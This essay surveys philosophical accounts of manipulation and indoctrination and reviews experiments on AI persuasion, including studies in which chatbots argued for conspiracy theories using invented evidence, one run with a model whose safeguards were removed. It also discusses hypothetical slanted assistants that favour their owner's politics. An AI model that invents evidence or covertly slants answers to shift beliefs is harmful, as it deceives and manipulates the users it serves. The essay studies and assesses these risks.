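Hardly any influence "bypasses reason" in the literal sense of working without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum more usefully define manipulation as "hidden influence" that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. But this definition leaves out a teenager who openly nags a parent for a new phone, which we still call manipulative. Another definition counts any non-rational influence on a decision. This includes nagging,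 but also graphic warnings about smoking, which may tell smokers nothing new and yet seem a fair way to make a real danger vivid.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account of manipulation as the most influential, but rejects it. In the philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. This fits Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who gives Othello unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions as well as false beliefs. But the account doesn't explain how peer pressure can be manipulative, because friends who truthfully tell a boy they will drop him unless he smokes haven't tricked him.

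Peer pressure is the natural example for the third account. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that a patient's refusal to take a drug would be upsetting. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. They call this manipulation because it is stronger than rational persuasion but weaker than coercion. However, a salesman who draws your attention away from the worst clause in a contract manipulates you without putting any pressure on you. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore claim only that some manipulation works through it.

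One simple definition of manipulation is that it is either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow proposed something close to this in 1978, when he defined it as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. His definition fits most of the examples but doesn't explain why we use the same word for such different things. Noggle answers in a 2025 book that both work by causing a mistake. Trickery causes a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure causes people to act against their own better judgement. But the boy who smokes to keep his friends may not be making either mistake if he cares more about the friendship than about his lungs. Shlomo Cohen has argued that no strict definition will work, and that influences only resemble the clearest cases of manipulation to varying degrees.

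AI researchers don't have to settle on a definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, identifying what people object to about an influence often matters more than agreeing on a definition. For a chatbot, we can ask whether its claims were true, whether it left out anything important, whether the user knew what it was trying to do, and whether it made disagreement unpleasant. Lawmakers need a sharper boundary, although the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough even for them.

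### What makes teaching indoctrination

Indoctrination means instilling beliefs so that a person holds them without regard to evidence and resists revising them. Philosophers of education have tried to distinguish it from ordinary teaching by its content, its method, the teacher's intention or its outcome. A Routledge anthology contains essays by several of the main figures in this debate, including Antony Flew, John White and Ivan Snook.

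Flew's slogan was "no doctrines, no indoctrination". Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, discusses a similar theory, that indoctrination is the teaching of an ideology, and objects that it would include ordinary civics lessons, since they promote democracy. White's counterexample to Flew's slogan is a teacher who wants pupils to believe that Melbourne is the capital of Australia and trains them never to look at a map or atlas. This seems to be indoctrination, but it involves no doctrine.

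Other philosophers look at whether the teaching lets students evaluate a belief rationally. But children often learn their times tables by chanting them, and that isn't usually called indoctrination. Ranalli also points out that skilled indoctrinators may teach students the standard arguments for a belief and rebuttals to the standard objections. Someone who can defend a belief well may therefore still have acquired it through indoctrination.

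White thought that teachers indoctrinate when they intend that nothing will ever shake a pupil's belief. This is too broad, because a mathematics teacher who proves that 2 is the only even prime number may hope for exactly that. Snook improved on this by saying that indoctrinators intend pupils to hold the belief "regardless of the evidence". But a committed Nazi schoolteacher in the 1930s might sincerely have thought there was no evidence against Nazism. He wouldn't then have intended his pupils to ignore any, yet he was surely indoctrinating them. Intention is an even worse guide with software, because people disagree about whether a chatbot can intend anything, and the company that built it might close its users' minds without planning to.

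The outcome-based account fits these cases best. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena define indoctrination as teaching that produces closed-minded belief. A closed-minded believer is "unable or unwilling to give due regard to reasons" for thinking otherwise, because of an excessive emotional attachment to the belief. The Nazi's pupils fit this description if his lessons worked, and so do the pupils who won't open an atlas. Children who chant their times tables don't fit it, because they would accept a correction, and neither do the mathematics pupils, whose certainty rests on a proof.

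Siegel (2009), in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*, accepts most of this but thinks the basic fault is a "non-evidential style of belief", meaning the person doesn't base the belief on evidence. He also doubts that emotional attachment is always the cause. He agrees with Callan and Arena that indoctrination comes in degrees and that people can recover from it.

We need to add to this account that the closed mind must result from teaching, since someone who develops a fixed delusion through illness hasn't been indoctrinated. A drawback of the account is that we can't tell whether a lesson was indoctrination just by watching it, because the same lesson might close one pupil's mind and leave another's open.

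In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Sonia Maria Pavel says she thinks the search for a definition of indoctrination is a mistake. She argues that any definition will also cover unavoidable parts of education, because children have to acquire a language, habits and attachments before they can reason about anything. She asks what it would mean for second graders to be suitably open-minded about the flag in their classroom. Her objection is strong against definitions based on method but weaker against Callan and Arena's, because a child who comes to love their country without reasoning may still be willing to hear it criticised ten years later.

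But Pavel is right that nobody can apply such a definition without judging the beliefs themselves. We don't call people closed-minded for refusing to spend an evening on the flat-Earth theory. To decide that someone hasn't given "due regard" to a reason, we have to decide how much regard it deserves. Researchers can't avoid this judgement, but they can make it less controversial by choosing topics where the evidence is clear.

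Propaganda, unlike manipulation or indoctrination, is a kind of campaign. The word usually means organised communication, aimed at many people, that promotes the sender's cause whether or not it helps the audience to judge that cause well. Propaganda can be made entirely of genuine material, as when a government at war publishes real photographs of the enemy's crimes but none of its own crimes. It often manipulates, and it may indoctrinate people if it works well enough. A leaflet that everyone throws away is still propaganda, but indoctrination has to succeed, so a lesson that changes nobody's mind is at most an attempt at it.

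### Four cases

These definitions give different answers about four ways in which an AI system might influence someone:

| Case | Is the conclusion true? | Is the method fair? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot argues someone out of a conspiracy theory with accurate facts | Yes | Yes | Persuasion |
| The same chatbot uses invented facts | Yes | No | Manipulation |
| An assistant quietly favours its owner's politics in every answer | Perhaps | No | Propaganda that manipulates |
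| A tutor teaches a true doctrine and discourages questions | Yes | No | Indoctrination, if it closes the student's mind |

Researchers have run experiments with chatbots like the one in the first case. Such a chatbot gives people reasons they can check, so it doesn't manipulate them on any of the main accounts. But it can still mislead them by leaving facts out. If the theory started with a real cover-up and the chatbot never mentions it, the user gets a distorted picture even if everything the chatbot says is true.

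When a chatbot persuades a user with invented facts, the user's reasoning works normally but starts from false premises. This is trickery if someone told the chatbot to lie. If the chatbot made up the facts by accident, nobody was trying to deceive the user, so it isn't manipulation on Noggle's 1996 account. The philosopher Michael Klenk has a definition that suits AI better, in which manipulators don't care whether their method shows people real reasons to change their minds. A company that trained a chatbot purely to win arguments and never checked its facts would meet this definition. The user hasn't been indoctrinated, though. They changed their mind because of apparent evidence, so they might well change it back if they learned the evidence was fake, even though their new belief is true.

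The politically slanted assistant manipulates because its influence is hidden, even if it never makes a false statement or puts pressure on anyone. Every summary has to put something first, so no answer is perfectly neutral, but that doesn't excuse a company that slants its assistant deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, with the example of a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. A man on his way to a job interview takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable.

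It is less clear whether the slanted assistant indoctrinates people. A user might be willing to consider other views but never come across them. On Callan and Arena's account, this user is still open-minded, although their beliefs may be as one-sided as a fanatic's. *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) recommends looking beyond the teacher and learner to the whole system of people with authority who produce or reinforce closed-mindedness. On that view, the assistant's slant would matter much more if schools and television shared it.

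The tutor comes closest to indoctrination, which can instil true beliefs as well as false ones. In *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (2022), Ranalli traces indoctrination to "epistemically insulating content", meaning teaching that includes the message that it is wrong to take the alternatives seriously. People can therefore be indoctrinated into liberal democratic beliefs as well as fascist ones. He also suggests that indoctrination may sometimes be harmless, as when children dogmatically believe that the Earth is round. But Callan and Arena, as quoted on a Pomona College page, argue that a teacher who uses their power over a learner to instil closed-minded belief violates the learner's "intellectual self-rule". Indoctrination also raises a practical worry, because scientists often discover that something everyone took to be true is false, and a student who has learned not to ask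 questions will be among the last to notice.

So whether a conclusion is true doesn't show whether the method was fair. In the 1970s, a doctor could honestly explain, from the best research of the time, that stress causes most stomach ulcers. The doctor was wrong but treated the patient fairly. Fact-checking can therefore miss unfair methods. It would catch the chatbot with invented facts, but it might find nothing wrong with the slanted assistant or the tutor.

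### How an experiment could detect indoctrination

Experiments on persuasion usually measure how much people agree with a claim. To show that an AI system had indoctrinated people, researchers would also have to measure whether the belief lasts and resists counter-evidence, and whether people have become less able or willing to give and weigh reasons. They would need to assign people at random to the system or to a comparison group, because many people are already closed-minded. Battaly (2018) describes a man called Paul who finds the idea of educating prisoners so ridiculous that he scrolls past any article in favour of it. If Paul had just spoken to a chatbot, researchers without a comparison group might wrongly attribute his closed-mindedness to the chatbot.

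Persistence is the easiest of these to measure, because researchers only have to ask the same questions again weeks or months later. It is also the weakest evidence, because people remember good arguments for years, so a lasting belief may be a sign of good teaching.

To test for resistance, researchers can give people evidence against their new belief and see how far they move. Suppose that someone is 80% confident of a claim, which is odds of 4 to 1. They then learn something that is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. By Bayes' theorem, their new odds should be

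$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{1}{4}=1$$

or 50% confidence. If they drop only to 78%, they have moved 2 percentage points when they should have moved 30.

Real evidence rarely comes with such exact numbers, and people may have a good reason to distrust its source. A better test is to give some people strong counter-evidence and others weak counter-evidence from the same source. People who are weighing the evidence should change their views more when it is strong. If the strength of the evidence makes much less difference among people who used the AI system than in the comparison group, the system has probably made them less responsive to evidence. Researchers could also offer everyone articles from both sides and record which ones they open, which would identify people who, like Paul, avoid reading the other side.

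Reasoning needs its own test because, as Siegel points out, an open-minded person can consider every objection and still judge them all badly. Researchers could show people new arguments on both sides of their belief, half of them with similar flaws, and ask them to find the mistakes. Asking people to defend their belief isn't enough, since indoctrinated people may have memorised a defence. Someone who finds the flaws only in the arguments against their own view isn't weighing reasons fairly. If they do equally badly on unrelated topics, the problem is probably a general weakness in reasoning rather than closed-mindedness about one subject.

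Researchers could then repeat this test and pay people for correct answers. If payment makes someone find the flaws on both sides, they can still weigh reasons but normally choose not to. On Callan and Arena's definition, being unwilling to weigh reasons is enough for indoctrination, even if the person still can.

A single conversation seems unlikely to have such an effect, given how intensive indoctrination works. *PRESSING YOUR BUTTONS* (Law, 2017) lists isolation, control, uncertainty, repetition and emotion as ways of shaping people's beliefs, and notes that cults often isolate their members. *Arousal, Capacity, and Intense Indoctrination* (Baron, 2001) proposes that stress and strong emotion reduce recruits' capacity for attention, which makes several kinds of social influence more effective. Someone who chats with a machine for ten minutes at home isn't isolated or exhausted, and can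 stop at any time. An assistant that the same person consults every day for years could provide a lot of repetition, so an experiment on indoctrination would have to last much longer than one conversation.

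## How well AI persuades in conversation, and why

A single conversation can change how strongly people agree with a claim, though it may be too short to indoctrinate anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, or the University of Oxford. They released their results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey from September.

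### AI against debaters and canvassers

In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then discussed it in typed messages with a partner who argued for it. Software chose the partner at random, and nobody told the participants whether it was a person or an AI. The typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics, because ratings can change for reasons other than the arguments, such as answering the same question twice.

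The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for people's initial ratings. An effect of 10 percentage points might mean that everyone moved from 50 to 60, or that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 and the rest didn't move.

The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved people by about 13 points on average. Every group of humans did worse:

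| Persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 workers from Prolific | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
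| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had good reasons to try hard. They voted on which issues to argue, received £30 an hour for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also earned more per conversation the closer their results came to the AI's.

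For the coaching, the debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

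The table makes coaching look even less useful than it was. The AI's 4.6-point lead over uncoached debaters is based on its average across all three experiments. In the uncoached debaters' own experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points, and in the experiment with coaching it led by 4.1. Some of that drop may be chance, given how little the debaters themselves improved.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments, because an average could hide a few exceptional persuaders. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Each estimate relies on a couple of dozen conversations or fewer, and the method pulls such uncertain estimates towards the group average, so it could understate the effect of an unusually persuasive person. Even without this adjustment, only three of the 318 estimates (the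 coached debaters have two each) were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

### When the AI has to write at human speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Its throughput, the amount of text or information it delivered in a given time, was far higher than any person could manage.

To find out how much this mattered, the researchers made the AI write replies of about 55 words and wait an average of 92 seconds before sending them. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, which left a difference of 0.0 points between it and the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The slowed-down AI also kept people talking for longer than the debaters, so it wrote roughly a quarter more text in total to get the same result.

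The researchers think the full-speed AI won because it could fit more facts into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. Participants who talked to the slower version rated its arguments lower and felt they had learned less. They also rated it lower on how well it understood them, but that drop was only about half as large. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and people.

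The 89% figure comes from group averages, which usually correlate much more strongly than individual conversations do. The experiment also changed the length and speed of replies together, without varying the number of claims separately. A 55-word reply has room for fewer facts, but also less room for a careful argument. So we can be confident that throughput gave the AI its lead, but less confident that the facts were responsible, although the number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of words did.

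It is also unclear why making more claims would persuade people more. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include one that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, which would be a much worse reason to change their minds.

In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and they were 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI's.

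### Donations and petitions

The fourth experiment measured donations of real money rather than ratings on a screen. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

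The result is striking, but a pound someone has just received is easy to give away. The experiment also removed whatever effect canvassers' voice and presence normally have.

AI's success at getting people to act may not have the same explanation as its success at changing opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, invited 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, which compared eight approaches to persuasion. The approach based on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, although it still raised the share who signed by 16.2 points.

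They found no correlation between how far a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it gained. With only 15 versions to compare in one experiment and eight in the other, they could have missed a moderate correlation. But another finding suggests that changing opinions and gaining signatures really are different. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Getting supporters to act differs from winning over opponents, and supporters may not need many more facts.

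In the donation experiment, the AI focused on what a gift would achieve, an approach that had worked for petitions. The researchers didn't test a slowed-down AI there, so we don't know whether the AI's lead over the canvassers also depended on its speed.

### Typed conversations between paid strangers

All of these participants had chosen to join a paid study and gave the persuader their attention for several minutes. Many people would close the window if a chatbot started arguing with them about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead held in most groups of participants, but none of those groups included people who would never agree to such a conversation.

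The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and friends or doctors might do much better. The experiments on opinions covered only ten British policy issues. Experienced politicians, negotiators and salespeople didn't take part. Nobody could copy and paste, which kept AI-written text out of the human conversations but also stopped people from using prepared answers. A campaigner who could paste from a good file of facts might close some of the gap with AI in how much information they can present.

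Humans may not be more persuasive than AI even face to face. A speaker can build rapport, but the researchers cite recent studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text.

### How much lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those from the first three experiments re-rated the proposals. About ten months had passed for most of them. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

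An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), re-surveyed people one month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42% of the original effect remained. The later follow-up found about a seventh left after ten months, whereas less than a thousandth would remain if the effect kept shrinking by the same share every month. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

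The small part of the effect that remained after ten months is evidence that the original effect was real. Participants might say what they think researchers want to hear straight after a conversation, but they are less likely to do so ten months later. Most of the effect faded, which is the opposite of what we would expect from indoctrination, since people don't quietly drop beliefs that they hold regardless of evidence.

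### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The 2025 study, which *Science* published in December of that year, is the main source of evidence on why some AI systems persuade better than others. More than 76,000 people in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Hackenburg and colleagues then compared the effects of changing the model, its training and its instructions:

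| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a written message by it | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Extra training to persuade, for models with public code | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Extra training to persuade, for commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to emphasise facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
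| Information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The extra training taught the system to favour replies likely to change people's minds. It raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, making the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. According to the prediction in the table, a hundredfold increase in computing power would produce a similar gain.

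Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their developers had already trained them heavily and their possible replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much. But the developers' own training made a large difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two were the same size.

Here too, the number of factual claims was the best predictor of success. It accounted for 44% of the variation between the versions the researchers tested, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. At that rate, the slowed-down AI in the 2026 study should have lost 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims, but it lost only 4.2. Extra claims probably add less when a conversation already contains many.

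The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When GPT-4o had to emphasise facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an estimated effect of 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation. Nearly 30% of these, or six or seven per conversation, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation in the study.

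Inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making so many claims rather than the cause of the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. This is mildly reassuring, because a company that wanted a persuasive chatbot would gain nothing by making its claims false, though it might still have little reason to remove false ones.

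Lin and colleagues published a related study in *Nature* the same month, on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* reports that talking to a chatbot could significantly change how people felt about a candidate. It says both studies attribute the effect more to accumulated factual claims than to psychological manipulation. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that the chatbots' claims were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so voters who meet a chatbot unprepared may react differently.

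News reports on the two studies emphasised that chatbots often did better than television advertisements. For the voter study, this comparison relied on other researchers' tests of advertisements on other people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made the comparison directly in an experiment with 12,988 people. One question was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. A 30-to-60-second campaign video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 points, and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3.

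But a speaker says only about 150 words in a minute, while the chatbots typically wrote 614. The chatbots' advantage over the video may therefore come as much from using more words as from making better arguments.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the *Science* study. Over their two experiments, the same instruction to emphasise facts made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models much less persuasive. GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7. So telling a model to use more facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive, even if the number of facts it uses usually predicts how persuasive it is.

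### Tailoring, detail and confidence

Tailoring arguments to what an AI knows about a person, which many people worry about, added little to its persuasiveness in the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues. They tried three methods. In the simplest, the model received the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it. In the other two, they trained the system on this information together with nine demographic and political details, such as age and party. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than a point.

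Adapting to the person may still help an AI persuade them, since a model can answer the particular objections they raise whether or not it has been told their age. The experiment measured only what a short profile adds to that. It didn't cover companies whose assistants have talked to someone every day for years, which know far more about them.

Confidence is another possible explanation. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports on a quiz with 1,242 participants. Some answered questions while others tried to talk them into a particular answer, and both groups could earn money by succeeding. Quiz-takers gave the answer their persuader wanted 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a person.

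The persuader argued for the right answer about half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so someone who ignored the persuader would still agree with it in about 50% of cases. Above that baseline, Claude had nearly twice as much influence as human persuaders. Claude's influence declined over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. The researchers suggest that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction.

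That explanation doesn't fit the 2026 contest with debaters, where the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans and adjusting for this didn't reduce its lead. Confident wording may matter more in a quiz, where people are looking for someone who knows the answer, than in an argument about policy.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed 304 people AI answers that varied in detail and tone. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident answers changed how sure people were of their view but were less likely to make them switch sides. The finding that detail helps fits the evidence from conversations, although these participants read one message at a time and couldn't reply.

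### Does it take human-like reasoning, or AGI?

The experiments suggest that reasoning plays a smaller role in AI persuasion than is assumed by those who fear that an AGI able to reason like a person could talk people into almost anything. The AI lost its entire lead over the debaters when it had to write short replies. If it had beaten them because it reasoned better, we would expect it to have kept at least some of that lead.

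The AI's faster output explains only its lead over champion debaters. At human speed, it still matched them, even though they had spent hours preparing, and it can't have done that by sheer quantity of facts. It had to pick relevant facts and respond to what the other person wrote, and it did this about as well as the debaters. Functionalists and their critics disagree about whether to call that reasoning or a good imitation of it, but the answer doesn't change the effect on the other person.

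In the *Science* study, models built with more computing power were more persuasive when all the models got the same training afterwards. But the way developers train a model can easily matter more than its size. Grok-3 had probably used the most computing power of any model in the study, yet its effect was 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the newer version of GPT-4o.

The evidence suggests that to persuade, a model needs enough ability to hold a relevant conversation, but beyond that, the amount of information it gives and the kind of training it has had matter more than further gains in general ability. A cleaner test would give a strong and a weak reasoner the same facts and word limit, but nobody seems to have run one.

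Persuasion at this level doesn't require AGI in any demanding sense of the term. Claude Opus 4.6, which was consistently the most persuasive model in the 2026 experiments, failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3 and rarely matched professionals on freelance projects. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote around 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before general intelligence (Krywko, 2025, *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*). He seems to have been right about typed conversations with strangers.

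An AGI could still be more persuasive than these systems. The trend in the *Science* study predicts a gain of only about 3 points from a hundred times more computing power, but it comes from single conversations with models that learned nothing lasting from them. A system with the long-term memory that current models lack could remember which arguments had failed with someone and try different ones later. It could also return to the subject before the effect of the last conversation had faded.

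## Persuading people of true and of false claims

A system that persuades well could talk people into or out of false beliefs. If true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones, persuasive AI would tend to leave people better informed even if some of its owners were dishonest. Researchers have tested this mostly with conspiracy theories, because the popular ones are usually false and their believers have a reputation for ignoring evidence.

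### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then had three rounds of typed conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers gave the model each person's reasons and instructed it to change that person's mind. A control group talked to the model about a neutral topic. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

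Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, belief had hardly risen again when people were asked ten days and two months later. By contrast, AI's effects on opinions about policy mostly faded within weeks. Perhaps people who learn that evidence was wrong have little reason to trust it again, whereas their opinions about policy also depend on their values and the news.

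These effects amount to a drop of about 20% in the average person's belief. The Conversation's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theory rabbit holes?* reports that 20% of people changed their minds, which is a different claim. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Nearly three-quarters of those who discussed their theory therefore still leaned towards believing it or were undecided.

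The psychologist Robbie Sutton made a similar point in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. He thinks the psychological needs that attract people to conspiracy theories remain after the conversation, and compares the theories to junk food that leaves you hungry. But if people believed only because of such needs, facts shouldn't have weakened their belief at all, let alone for two months. Sutton's account fits the most committed believers better, since the effect was only 5.8 points among people who gave their theory the highest rating for importance.

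The study's researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a notice from the publisher of *Science*. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 people, and they still report a drop of about 20% that lasted two months. The point estimates above come from the original analysis, so they may change slightly. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments, which is more reassuring than a reanalysis by the original team.

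Later studies examined what makes these conversations work. For *Just the facts*, the same three researchers varied features of the conversation across eight groups with 1,297 people in total, and the effect survived most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human, so the effect doesn't depend on trusting a machine more than a person. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, a study of 1,224 believers, the debunking conversation reduced belief and also made participants who had started out unfavourable towards Jews more favourable.

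All of these theories are old enough for a model to have trained on many rebuttals. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a harder test with 1,514 people, soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A chatbot lowered confidence in theories about these events by about 7 points. This was roughly half the earlier effect, but five to seven times the reduction from a fact sheet with 15 cited items. When the chatbot had few facts, it asked people to examine their own evidence and warned against jumping to conclusions.

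After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked to the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth would be hidden from the public. This may mean they had learned a habit of caution as well as some facts, but a similar follow-up after Kirk's death was less conclusive.

### Talking people into them

These experiments don't show that truth has an advantage, because the AI always argued for the side that was probably right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) made the AI argue for both sides. They recruited 3,996 Americans for four experiments and asked each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 could take part. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the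 experiments it was allowed to invent evidence. A separate AI check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, whose safeguards made almost no difference. The model still tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points.

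In both experiments, people rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that debunked it, and thought its arguments were better. They considered the two about equally unbiased. This suggests that users may not notice when a chatbot is misleading them.

The AI had some advantages when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the AI debunked their theory, compared with 7% when it promoted the theory. So the model could persuade many people that a theory might have some truth to it, but it rarely turned someone unsure into a firm believer.

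Corrections also worked. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory learned afterwards that the AI might have lied to them, then talked to a second AI that rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation, then fell to 10% after the correction. Beliefs that change so easily in response to evidence aren't the result of indoctrination.

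But the correction came immediately, from a system that had access to the whole conversation. Someone misled by a chatbot at home won't normally get such a correction. The researchers rightly corrected everybody, so we don't know whether a false belief from an AI would last two months, as the effect of debunking did.

The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to post it. After a debunking conversation, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After the AI had argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by less than 9 points with each of the four models. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect. Nobody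 published anything, so the results show only what people expected to do.

### Telling the model to stay truthful

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues gave the ordinary GPT-4o a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate claims when persuading. The rise in belief dropped from 11.9 points to 4.6, while debunking remained about as strong as before, at 11.0 points.

The constraint worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. It often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the model promoted the theory but was only 64% as persuasive as before. The share of its supporting claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

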